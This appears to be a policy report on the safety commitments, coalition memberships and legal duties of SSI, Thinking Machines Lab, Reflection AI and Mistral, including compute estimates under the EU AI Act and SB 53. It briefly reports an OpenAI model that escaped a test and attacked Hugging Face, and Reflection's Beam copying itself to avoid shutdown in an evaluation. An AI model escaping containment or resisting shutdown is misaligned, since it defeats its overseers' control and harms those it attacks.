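In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's secretive, voluntary safety reviews apparently excluded open-weight models, including Reflection AI's. According to the job advert, the role includes working with government AI safety institutes on pre-release testing, but the Beam report doesn't mention any institute testing the model.

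Reflection AI has still done more of what the Seoul pledge calls for than Mistral, which signed it. Reflection has a framework, tested its model against named categories of severe risk, and published detailed results, including some unflattering ones. But it hasn't clearly promised to withhold a model under stated conditions, and that promise is the core of the pledge.

### Can the baseline keep rising?

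Whether Reflection AI would ever withhold a model depends largely on what it compares the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls measuring marginal risk generally sensible. A company can measure the risk its model adds compared with a world in which an attacker has no AI model. But some companies have recently begun to compare themselves with competitors, and their frameworks let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Reflection AI goes further and uses this kind of comparison to decide whether to release weights.

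A baseline of competitors' models rises whenever a competitor releases a better one, while a baseline without AI stays roughly the same. If every developer treats a 5% increase in dangerous ability as immaterial, 15 successive releases could each add 5% without any developer breaking its own rule. The last model would be about twice as dangerous as the one they started from (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1).

Beam's result on the pathogen test shows how this could happen. Reflection AI had good reason to treat a lead of one answer in 300 as immaterial. But the next developer can now compare its model with Beam, whose 61% is the new top score. The baseline on this test was already far above the human experts' score before Beam, so "no worse than other open models" permits a model to score far above experts.

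The usual reply is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equivalent, and that argument is strong in Beam's case. If Reflection AI had kept Beam closed, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which are better than Beam at several of the dangerous tasks Reflection AI tested. Businesses would also have had one fewer alternative to Chinese models, which Marshall reported many American companies use because they are cheap.

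The reply works less well as a permanent rule, partly because models with similar test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Reflection AI promotes Beam mainly for needing fewer tokens, and so less money, to finish a task, which could also make misuse cheaper. The company says it considers whether a model makes harm more accessible, but its published comparisons cover ability and refusals, not cost.

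The reply also fails once a developer has the most capable open model, and the same would be true for Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection AI wrote in its October 2025 post that it wanted open models "so capable that they become the obvious choice", and it is already training a larger model. If it succeeds, it will have to specify in its framework how much additional danger is acceptable.

The visible parts of the framework don't set an absolute limit on dangerous abilities. Even the Critical rating for cyberattacks depends on what other models are available. If a competitor released a model that could help someone shut down a power grid, an equally capable model from Reflection AI apparently wouldn't be rated Critical. A closed frontier model without robust safeguards could have the same effect, although its owner could still fix or withdraw it, which Reflection AI couldn't do with released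 weights. The loss-of-control rating comes closer to an absolute limit because its description of Critical concerns whether operators can control the model, regardless of what other developers have released.

Reflection AI could add an absolute limit using tests it already runs. For example, it could promise not to release a model's weights if novices using the model can produce a workable plan for making a pandemic virus, even if another open model would help them just as much. The company would need a larger trial than the one for Beam, and preferably some laboratory work, which it says it has begun to arrange for more capable models.

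If only one company kept to a fixed limit, it would sometimes hold back a useful model while attackers downloaded a competitor's. The limit would prevent much more harm if all the leading open-weight developers, including the Chinese ones, adopted it, but no existing pledge calls for this. Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own thresholds, so Reflection AI could sign it and keep measuring its models against the latest open release.

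## Which coalitions have the four companies joined?

Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab each joined two coalitions that Nvidia set up in 2026. The Nemotron Coalition builds open models. The Open Secure AI Alliance builds open tools for cyber defence and argues against broad limits on open models. Neither coalition appears to require members to have a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is not listed as a member of either. In June 2025, none of the four companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for severe risks.

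### Who could join the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit established in 2023, works on large risks to public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its member companies fund it and sit on its operating board, and it doesn't lobby. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it develops best practices, advances the science of AI safety, and helps companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum's *Membership* page listed six members in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others may have joined since.

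A company with no released model could probably join the Forum. The Forum asks for evidence that a member has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, and an unreleased model could be that evidence. SSI could show its work to the Forum in private, as it did to Nvidia. However, the Forum also says it wants members able to "develop and deploy" such systems, which leaves some doubt.

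To join the Forum, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and "publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks". SSI has disclosed no guidelines, so it couldn't join, however good its models were. Mistral would have trouble too, even though the Forum, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't require risk thresholds. Because thresholds aren't required, Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 post on open weights and Reflection AI's Open Safety Framework would probably be enough.

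The Forum also wants evidence of a review process that can delay or suspend a deployment. Thinking Machines Lab could point to its handling of Inkling 2 Small. Reflection AI's report on Beam doesn't say what happens to a model rated above "Limited", so the company would have to explain that. The remaining conditions are that a company supports outside evaluations and studies of AI's effects on society, and promises to take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years. The funding requirement is unlikely to be an obstacle for companies that have raised billions.

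Mistral's excuse that it isn't at the frontier would be weaker under the Forum's membership rules than under the Seoul text. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. Mistral Large 4 might qualify on hacking ability alone, because no model more than a year old is likely to have outscored its preview on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index. But the Forum wants a range of tests, so one index may not be enough.

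Non-members can read the Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs and technical reports, but they miss its private work. This includes an information-sharing programme and, according to the Forum, workstreams on biology, cyber, nuclear risks, security and safety frameworks. If a member discovered a new way to get round safeguards, it could warn the other members before the method became public, and Mistral or Reflection AI might hear about it much later.

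Three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a second body. OpenAI confirmed the plan in September 2026, and the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

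They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has said what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules. Still, shared testing standards would make it easier to compare, say, Beam's results with Inkling's. The four companies could ask to join, but three of their largest competitors are writing the first draft.

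### Testing agreements with governments

In the United States, companies can arrange for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to test their models. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Mistral are not among these five companies.

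According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), Reflection AI agreed in May to supply models to the US national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a federal research programme. That makes another part of the government, the Department of Energy, a customer. The department might learn a lot about the models by using them, but a supply deal does not replace an agreement to look for severe risks before release.

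Companies can also give a government access without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that they haven't. It is unclear whether any of the four has an arrangement with CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute.

An agreement with CAISI would be useful to all four companies. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified settings. This would give Reflection AI a test that its own report on Beam lacks. SSI could take part without releasing anything, since some of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 were of advanced models that were still unreleased.

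An agreement is better evidence that officials have examined a model than that the model is safe. CAISI published no list of results that a model must achieve under the agreements it announced in May, and any improvements that follow from them are voluntary. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

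There are also doubts about the independence of the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence the tests, a company's good result will be harder to trust.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

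Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for defending against cyberattacks. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab were on the launch-day list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. Mistral was not on that list, but it is on the longer one in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*.

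SSI is on neither list, although it announced its own partnership with Nvidia on the day the alliance began. Its absence isn't surprising, because it has no open models or tools to contribute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are missing too.

The alliance is hard to classify as either a safety body or a promotional one. Its members do practical security work. Hugging Face, for example, contributed a file format that stores model weights without letting the file secretly run harmful code. But Nvidia used the launch to ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed companies. Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run open models, and three of the four companies release such models, so Nvidia and those three have a commercial interest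 in this argument.

Nvidia's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the intruder turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

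The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that they can run themselves. Keeping weights closed also didn't prevent a serious attack. The incident is weaker evidence against limiting the release of more dangerous models, because Hugging Face already had an open model that was good enough, and a closed developer could have given a verified defender a version that refused less.

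The Open Secure AI Alliance's most promising safety project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes that SAFE confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, promptly tell the people affected, and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. SAFE was still a proposal open for comments in September 2026.

SAFE could help open-weight developers in particular learn when their models are misused. Reflection AI can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy of Beam, but a security company investigating an attack might find Beam on the attacker's server. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks are in the alliance and could report such a case. Reporting would work only if members disclosed incidents that embarrassed them or their partners, which a proposal can't guarantee.

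### The Nemotron Coalition

Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab were founding members of the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 16 March. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity and Sarvam. SSI was not a founding member.

The members agreed to help build an open model, which Nvidia would train on its own cloud service and use as a basis for its Nemotron 4 family. Mistral and Nvidia would develop the first base model together, and the other members would contribute data, evaluations and expertise to its later training. Nvidia expected Thinking Machines Lab to collaborate on data and Reflection AI to work on "dependable open systems".

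The announcement barely mentions safety. Misha Laskin of Reflection AI was the only executive Nvidia quoted who brought it up, saying his company was joining to build "frontier open and safe models". Arthur Mensch spoke of a foundation for developers to build on, and Mira Murati spoke of "democratizing frontier AI capabilities". The evaluations Nvidia described seem to focus mainly on performance. For example, Cursor was to supply datasets for testing how well the model handles real programming work.

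The announcement also does not specify who would decide whether the finished model is safe to release. Mistral has no published framework to apply to a jointly developed model, and its partners would contribute data to a model whose release they might not control. A sensible arrangement would have one company run the dangerous-capability tests and let members see the results before the weights are released. The members may have agreed on this privately.

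The press release isn't a binding promise about the model. Nvidia added a standard legal notice that its statements should not be taken as a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Membership is evidence of whom the three companies work with and what they want to build, but it is little evidence of how carefully they would release it.

### Joint letters and founders' signatures

The clearest example of a joint letter is the July 2025 appeal to pause parts of the EU's AI Act. Mensch signed it as one of many company heads, so it is reasonable to read it as Mistral's position as well as his own. But the letter contained no commitments about Mistral's models.

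A founder's personal view commits the company even less. Ilya Sutskever discussed a cap on AI systems' power with Dwarkesh Patel. If he signed a letter calling for that cap, we would learn something about his beliefs, but the letter would commit SSI only if the company adopted the same position. Founders can also leave, as Daniel Gross left SSI.

Nvidia wrote the alliance's launch post and named more than a hundred partners in it, but that doesn't mean each partner approved every sentence. Four days after the launch, Thinking Machines Lab published its own view that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. That view is compatible with opposing blanket restrictions, but someone who read only the alliance's post would get a much simpler idea of what the company thinks.

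### Can outside testers replace membership?

Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI both hired outside organisations to test their models, which probably did more for the safety of those releases than joining a coalition would have. Irregular found that Beam completed none of the longer hacking operations in its tests, which is direct evidence about Beam, whereas membership of the Forum shows only that a company once met the Forum's conditions.

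Other developers benefit from this testing only if the company publishes enough detail. Reflection AI's report describes the scenario in which Beam copied itself to avoid a shutdown, so another developer could try the same test on its own model. Developers can learn almost nothing from Thinking Machines Lab's one-sentence summary of the outside tests on Inkling. Neither company has to tell anyone about a problem it discovers after release.

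| Channel | Incident reports | Common thresholds | What other developers can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | An information-sharing programme | None required for membership | Issue briefs and technical reports |
| CAISI agreement | Information goes to the government | None announced | Whatever CAISI or the company publishes |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Proposed, through SAFE | None announced | Open tools and research |
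| Nemotron Coalition | None announced | None announced | The shared model |
| Planned Standards Authority | Would set reporting standards | Would set testing standards, perhaps including thresholds | Not yet decided |
| Hired testers and published research | Only if the company chooses | None | Whatever the company publishes |

The biggest gap is the lack of common thresholds. Open-weight developers could conveniently agree on a shared limit through the alliance, because Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab all belong to it. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't on Nvidia's list of members, and their models set much of the baseline that the American companies use.

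Outside testing and published research can replace some of what membership offers, particularly for a company that reports its results as fully as Reflection AI did. They can't replace a private warning about a new attack, and they give the company's competitors no reason to hold back. A company could join a coalition and also do outside testing and publish research. Mistral has also signed a narrower pledge on child safety.

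The table gives the latest date for which each membership list or announcement is available.

| Body or agreement | Main purpose | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) | Safety | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |
| CAISI testing agreements (May 2026) | Safety testing | Not among the five named | Not among the five named | Not among the five named | Not among the five named |
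| UK AI Security Institute | Safety testing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Child-safety pledge (2024) | Safety | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (from 27 July 2026) | Cyber defence and promotion of open models | Not listed | Member at launch | Member at launch | Member, on the later list |
| Nemotron Coalition (16 March 2026) | Building open models | Not listed | Founding member | Founding member | Founding member |

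## Which safety laws apply to these companies?

No law in force in December 2026 appears to have required Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI or Mistral to publish a safety framework. Legal duties matter when judging whether a company's mission explains its conduct, because a company that publishes a document to avoid a fine has shown only that it obeys the law.

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closest to applying to these companies. All three base their safety rules for models on how much compute was used in training. Under the two American laws, the fuller duties also depend on a company's revenue.

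| Law | Who has safety duties | What they must publish | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | A summary of training content, for every general-purpose model. No safety document, apart from summaries that signatories of the EU code may owe | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | A transparency report for each new frontier model. Above $500 million in revenue, also a safety framework and the results of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
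| RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same documents as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation, but only if they don't charge for the model and it doesn't carry systemic risk.

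Providers of systemic-risk models must also test each model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.

A provider whose model meets the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

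For the first year, the Commission could not punish breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a startup with little revenue, the maximum would be €15 million. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. This later deadline applies to Mistral's Medium 3, but not to Large 3 or Large 4.

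The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those for sensitive uses, to December 2027 or later. But the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review, so Mistral didn't get the pause in those rules that Mensch had asked for.

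### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It deals with "catastrophic risk", defined partly by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When it releases such a model, it has to publish a transparency report. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

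Only "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI labs, that a large developer's framework is legally binding. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

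New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how later amendments brought the law closer to California's. They replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

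The final RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 because it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to have more detailed frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company can't avoid it just by having its offices elsewhere. But nobody had to publish anything under the Act by 6 December 2026.

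The American rules may change again. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (June 2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, and then having federal law override the states' own rules.

### How much computing power did Beam take?

Reflection AI's Beam shows how much can depend on what a law counts. By the same rule of thumb as for Large 4 and Inkling, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took:

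6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The hardware gives a similar answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. Average utilisation, the share of that peak actually achieved, was 18%. The company spent 77% of the time on work that it kept:

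6,144 × (1.89 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 operations

A shorter second stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, lasted about four days. If it used as many chips as the first, it added roughly 0.5 × 10^24 operations.

The uncertain part is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. At full speed they would have performed:

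10,500 × (2.42 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 5.7 × 10^25 operations

Chips never run at full speed for four weeks, so the total depends on their utilisation:

| Utilisation during reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Total with the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| 11% | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 18%, as in pretraining | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
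| 100%, which is impossible in practice | 5.7 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

The total therefore can't realistically have passed 10^26. Even if the chips did all the work in eight-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles their peak speed, they would have had to run at more than 80% of that peak to do so.

It could have passed 10^25 operations, but probably didn't. Most of the chips were generating the model's attempts at tasks, and generating text one token at a time usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. With 100 million attempts, passing 10^25 would therefore have required an average of about 330,000 tokens per attempt. That seems too long, since the median attempt took about 12 minutes, including time spent running software tools. But this calculation leaves out the work of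 rereading earlier text, so a total above 10^25 is still possible.

The EU's rules for counting training compute may make the question irrelevant. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data that they later discarded. Exceptions include the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another.

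Reflection AI built Beam this way. The four weeks of reinforcement learning produced a separate model, which the company calls its "agentic expert". The company then trained the version of Beam from before reinforcement learning to imitate both the agentic expert and a second model that had been trained for safety and conversation. On a literal reading of the guidelines, Reflection AI can leave the expert's reinforcement learning out of Beam's total, which would then be about 4 × 10^24 plus whatever the distillation took.

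This exception weakens the threshold, because a company could use most of its compute on a model it never releases and pass the abilities on to one that stays below 10^25. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model based on its abilities. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company qualifies as a frontier developer based on what it has trained, even if it releases nothing. Reflection AI would therefore have to check both Beam and the agentic expert, but both fall well short of the threshold of 10^26 operations. The larger model it is now training could make it a frontier developer.

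### Inkling and Mistral Large 4

Inkling is the Thinking Machines Lab model most likely to be over the EU threshold. Its pretraining took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold by less than the 30% error that the Commission accepts. Raschka, who writes technical guides to AI models, notes that the company collected more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. If these averaged 50,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would have added about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 4% to 5%.

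If Inkling is over the threshold, its open-source licence doesn't exempt it, and Thinking Machines Lab had to notify the Commission. The company could have argued in the notification that the model isn't among the most advanced. It says in the model card that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to loss of control. Notifications aren't normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company made this argument or whether the Commission agreed.

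The company appointed a representative in the EU, whom it names in Inkling's training summary. Foreign providers of open-source models can sometimes skip this step, but not if the model carries systemic risk. The appointment doesn't show that the company thinks Inkling carries such risk, because selling access to Inkling through Tinker might rule out the exemption anyway.

Inkling-Small is almost certainly below the threshold. It has 12 billion active parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, so it would have needed about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25, three times as many as the larger model used.

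The estimate that Mistral Large 4's 3,800 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about a month assumed 40% utilisation, which Beam's figures suggest was generous. At 18%, the same chips would need about ten weeks. That is still a plausible training time for a flagship model, so Large 4 could well be over the EU threshold. Reaching 10^26 would have taken about ten months even at 40%, so SB 53 probably doesn't apply to it.

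| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California and New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, depending on the reinforcement learning | Probably not | No |
| Inkling | At least about 1.1 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Inkling-Small | Not known | Very unlikely | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not known, but 10^25 would take its chips one to two and a half months | Quite possibly | Very unlikely |

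### Safe Superintelligence and the revenue test

Under the American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whether a company must publish a safety framework depends on its revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. SSI has no product, so it could spend all of the roughly $8 billion it has raised on training a superintelligence without ever having to publish one.

California adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to the company's own. An affiliate is one that controls the company, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Nvidia's investment wouldn't make Nvidia an affiliate unless the investment gave it control.

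The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If SSI released its first product in January 2027 and earned $600 million from it that year, it would become a large developer only in 2028, after the product had been on sale for a year. That delay could matter because SSI's first product could be a superintelligence, whereas most startups' first products are modest enough for the delay to be harmless.

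Some of SB 53 would apply earlier. If SSI began training a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceptively got round its developer's controls. It also couldn't stop employees who work on risk from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. These are useful checks on a secretive company, but the clause on fines that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large frontier developers, so there would be little to enforce these duties.

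The duty to report on the risks of internal use would be especially relevant to SSI, which uses its models only internally. But that duty also applies only to large developers.

The EU's AI Act doesn't currently cover SSI either. It excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and SSI hasn't put a model on any market.

### Which documents did the law require?

The law explains surprisingly few of the safety documents that these companies have published.

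| Document | Company | Did a law require its publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of training content for Ministral 3 and Inkling | Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab | Yes, the EU AI Act |
| General statement on training data | Thinking Machines Lab | Probably, under a separate California law |
| Safety sections of the Inkling model cards | Thinking Machines Lab | No |
| *A Safe Path to Open Weights* | Thinking Machines Lab | No |
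| Open Safety Framework and the safety results for Beam | Reflection AI | No |
| Refusal rates and testing plans for Large 4 | Mistral | Apparently not |
| Founding statement | SSI | No |

A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data if Californians can use their systems (Plural Policy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* seems to be a response to that law. The document is very general and doesn't address severe risks.

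Reflection AI deserves the most credit for going beyond its legal duties, because it published a long report that includes unflattering results. Even if Beam had passed 10^25 operations, the EU would not have required such a report, though it would have required the company to assess the risks and answer to the AI Office.

The law may still have influenced these companies. Reflection AI calls its four areas of concern "systemic-risk categories", which is the EU's term. The Inkling model card gives the release date, languages, intended uses, and types of input and output, much as a transparency report under SB 53 would. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon saves itself work later by writing its documents in the right form now. A voluntary document may therefore be early compliance rather than the result of a safety mission.

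As companies grow, it will become harder to tell their voluntary safety practices from those the law requires. OpenAI (2026) has made this easier by publishing one framework that explains how it meets the California and EU rules and keeping a separate one that includes practices beyond the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) marks which passages derive from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab could do the same in their next frameworks, so that readers can see what they added by choice.

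### Do these laws make pledges redundant?

For a company that crosses the thresholds, the laws are much stronger than the Seoul commitments. Mistral missed its Seoul deadline and faced no penalty, but under SB 53 a large developer could be fined for failing to publish a framework or for breaking the promises in it. The laws also apply automatically to new companies once they cross the thresholds, without an invitation or another summit.

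There is also good reason to leave smaller companies out, because a startup with a weak model would gain little from hiring lawyers to write a framework. George, Dahl and colleagues write in *Compliance in a Global AI Market* that California combined compute and revenue criteria to cover a limited number of developers and match oversight to the scale of the potential risk.

But the thresholds leave out some of the companies that matter here. SSI could build the most dangerous model in the world before it had a customer. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Large 4 was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it got the top score on part of an independent hacking index. Beam was trained with even fewer and came first on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

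CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the AI Act already covers foreign and open-weight developers of the most capable models, but is hard to enforce because models released abroad can still be downloaded in Europe. It gives DeepSeek as an example. A developer's promise about what it won't release therefore still matters.

The laws also don't set a common limit on dangerous abilities. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a cautious company that promises more has more legal obligations than one that promises little.

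A new pledge would be most useful if it covered these gaps. For example, companies could promise to publish a framework before training any model with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue and whether or not they plan to release it. SSI would then have to explain its approach while it could still change its plans. The promise would add little work for Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, because they already owe the AI Office much of the same analysis for any model of that size that they offer in Europe.

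## What do studies show about who joins and keeps voluntary pledges?

Four companies are too few to show whether companies would keep a new pledge. Researchers have scored larger groups of AI developers on their promises, and management scholars have studied hundreds of chemical and power companies that made voluntary promises in the 1990s. In several of these studies, the first companies to sign did better than those that signed later, but there is little evidence that signing itself made companies behave better.

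### Scores for AI companies

The Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

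They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only that company's own documents. The two agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

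It is hard to tell whether the July group outscored the September group because early signatories are more committed or because of company size and Frontier Model Forum membership. Six of the seven July signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection AI, was much smaller than the others and scored 37%, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better.

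The scores also measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero for it. A company that made no audio or image models could get all four watermarking points, 13% of the total, without doing anything. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results can't show whether signing changed what anyone did.

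Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

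The standard is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or with promises it later ignores. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results. They also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third.

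Eight companies appear in both studies, in nearly the same order (the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings). OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both, and Nvidia and Cohere take the bottom two. This agreement is some evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary. However, both studies relied on public documents, which favours companies with enough staff to write them.

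### Mistral's place in the AI Safety Index

Of these three assessments, only the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades any of the four companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies. Mistral came last with an F, averaging 0.33 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. It got an F in five of the six areas and a D- for sharing information. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66, which is a C+.

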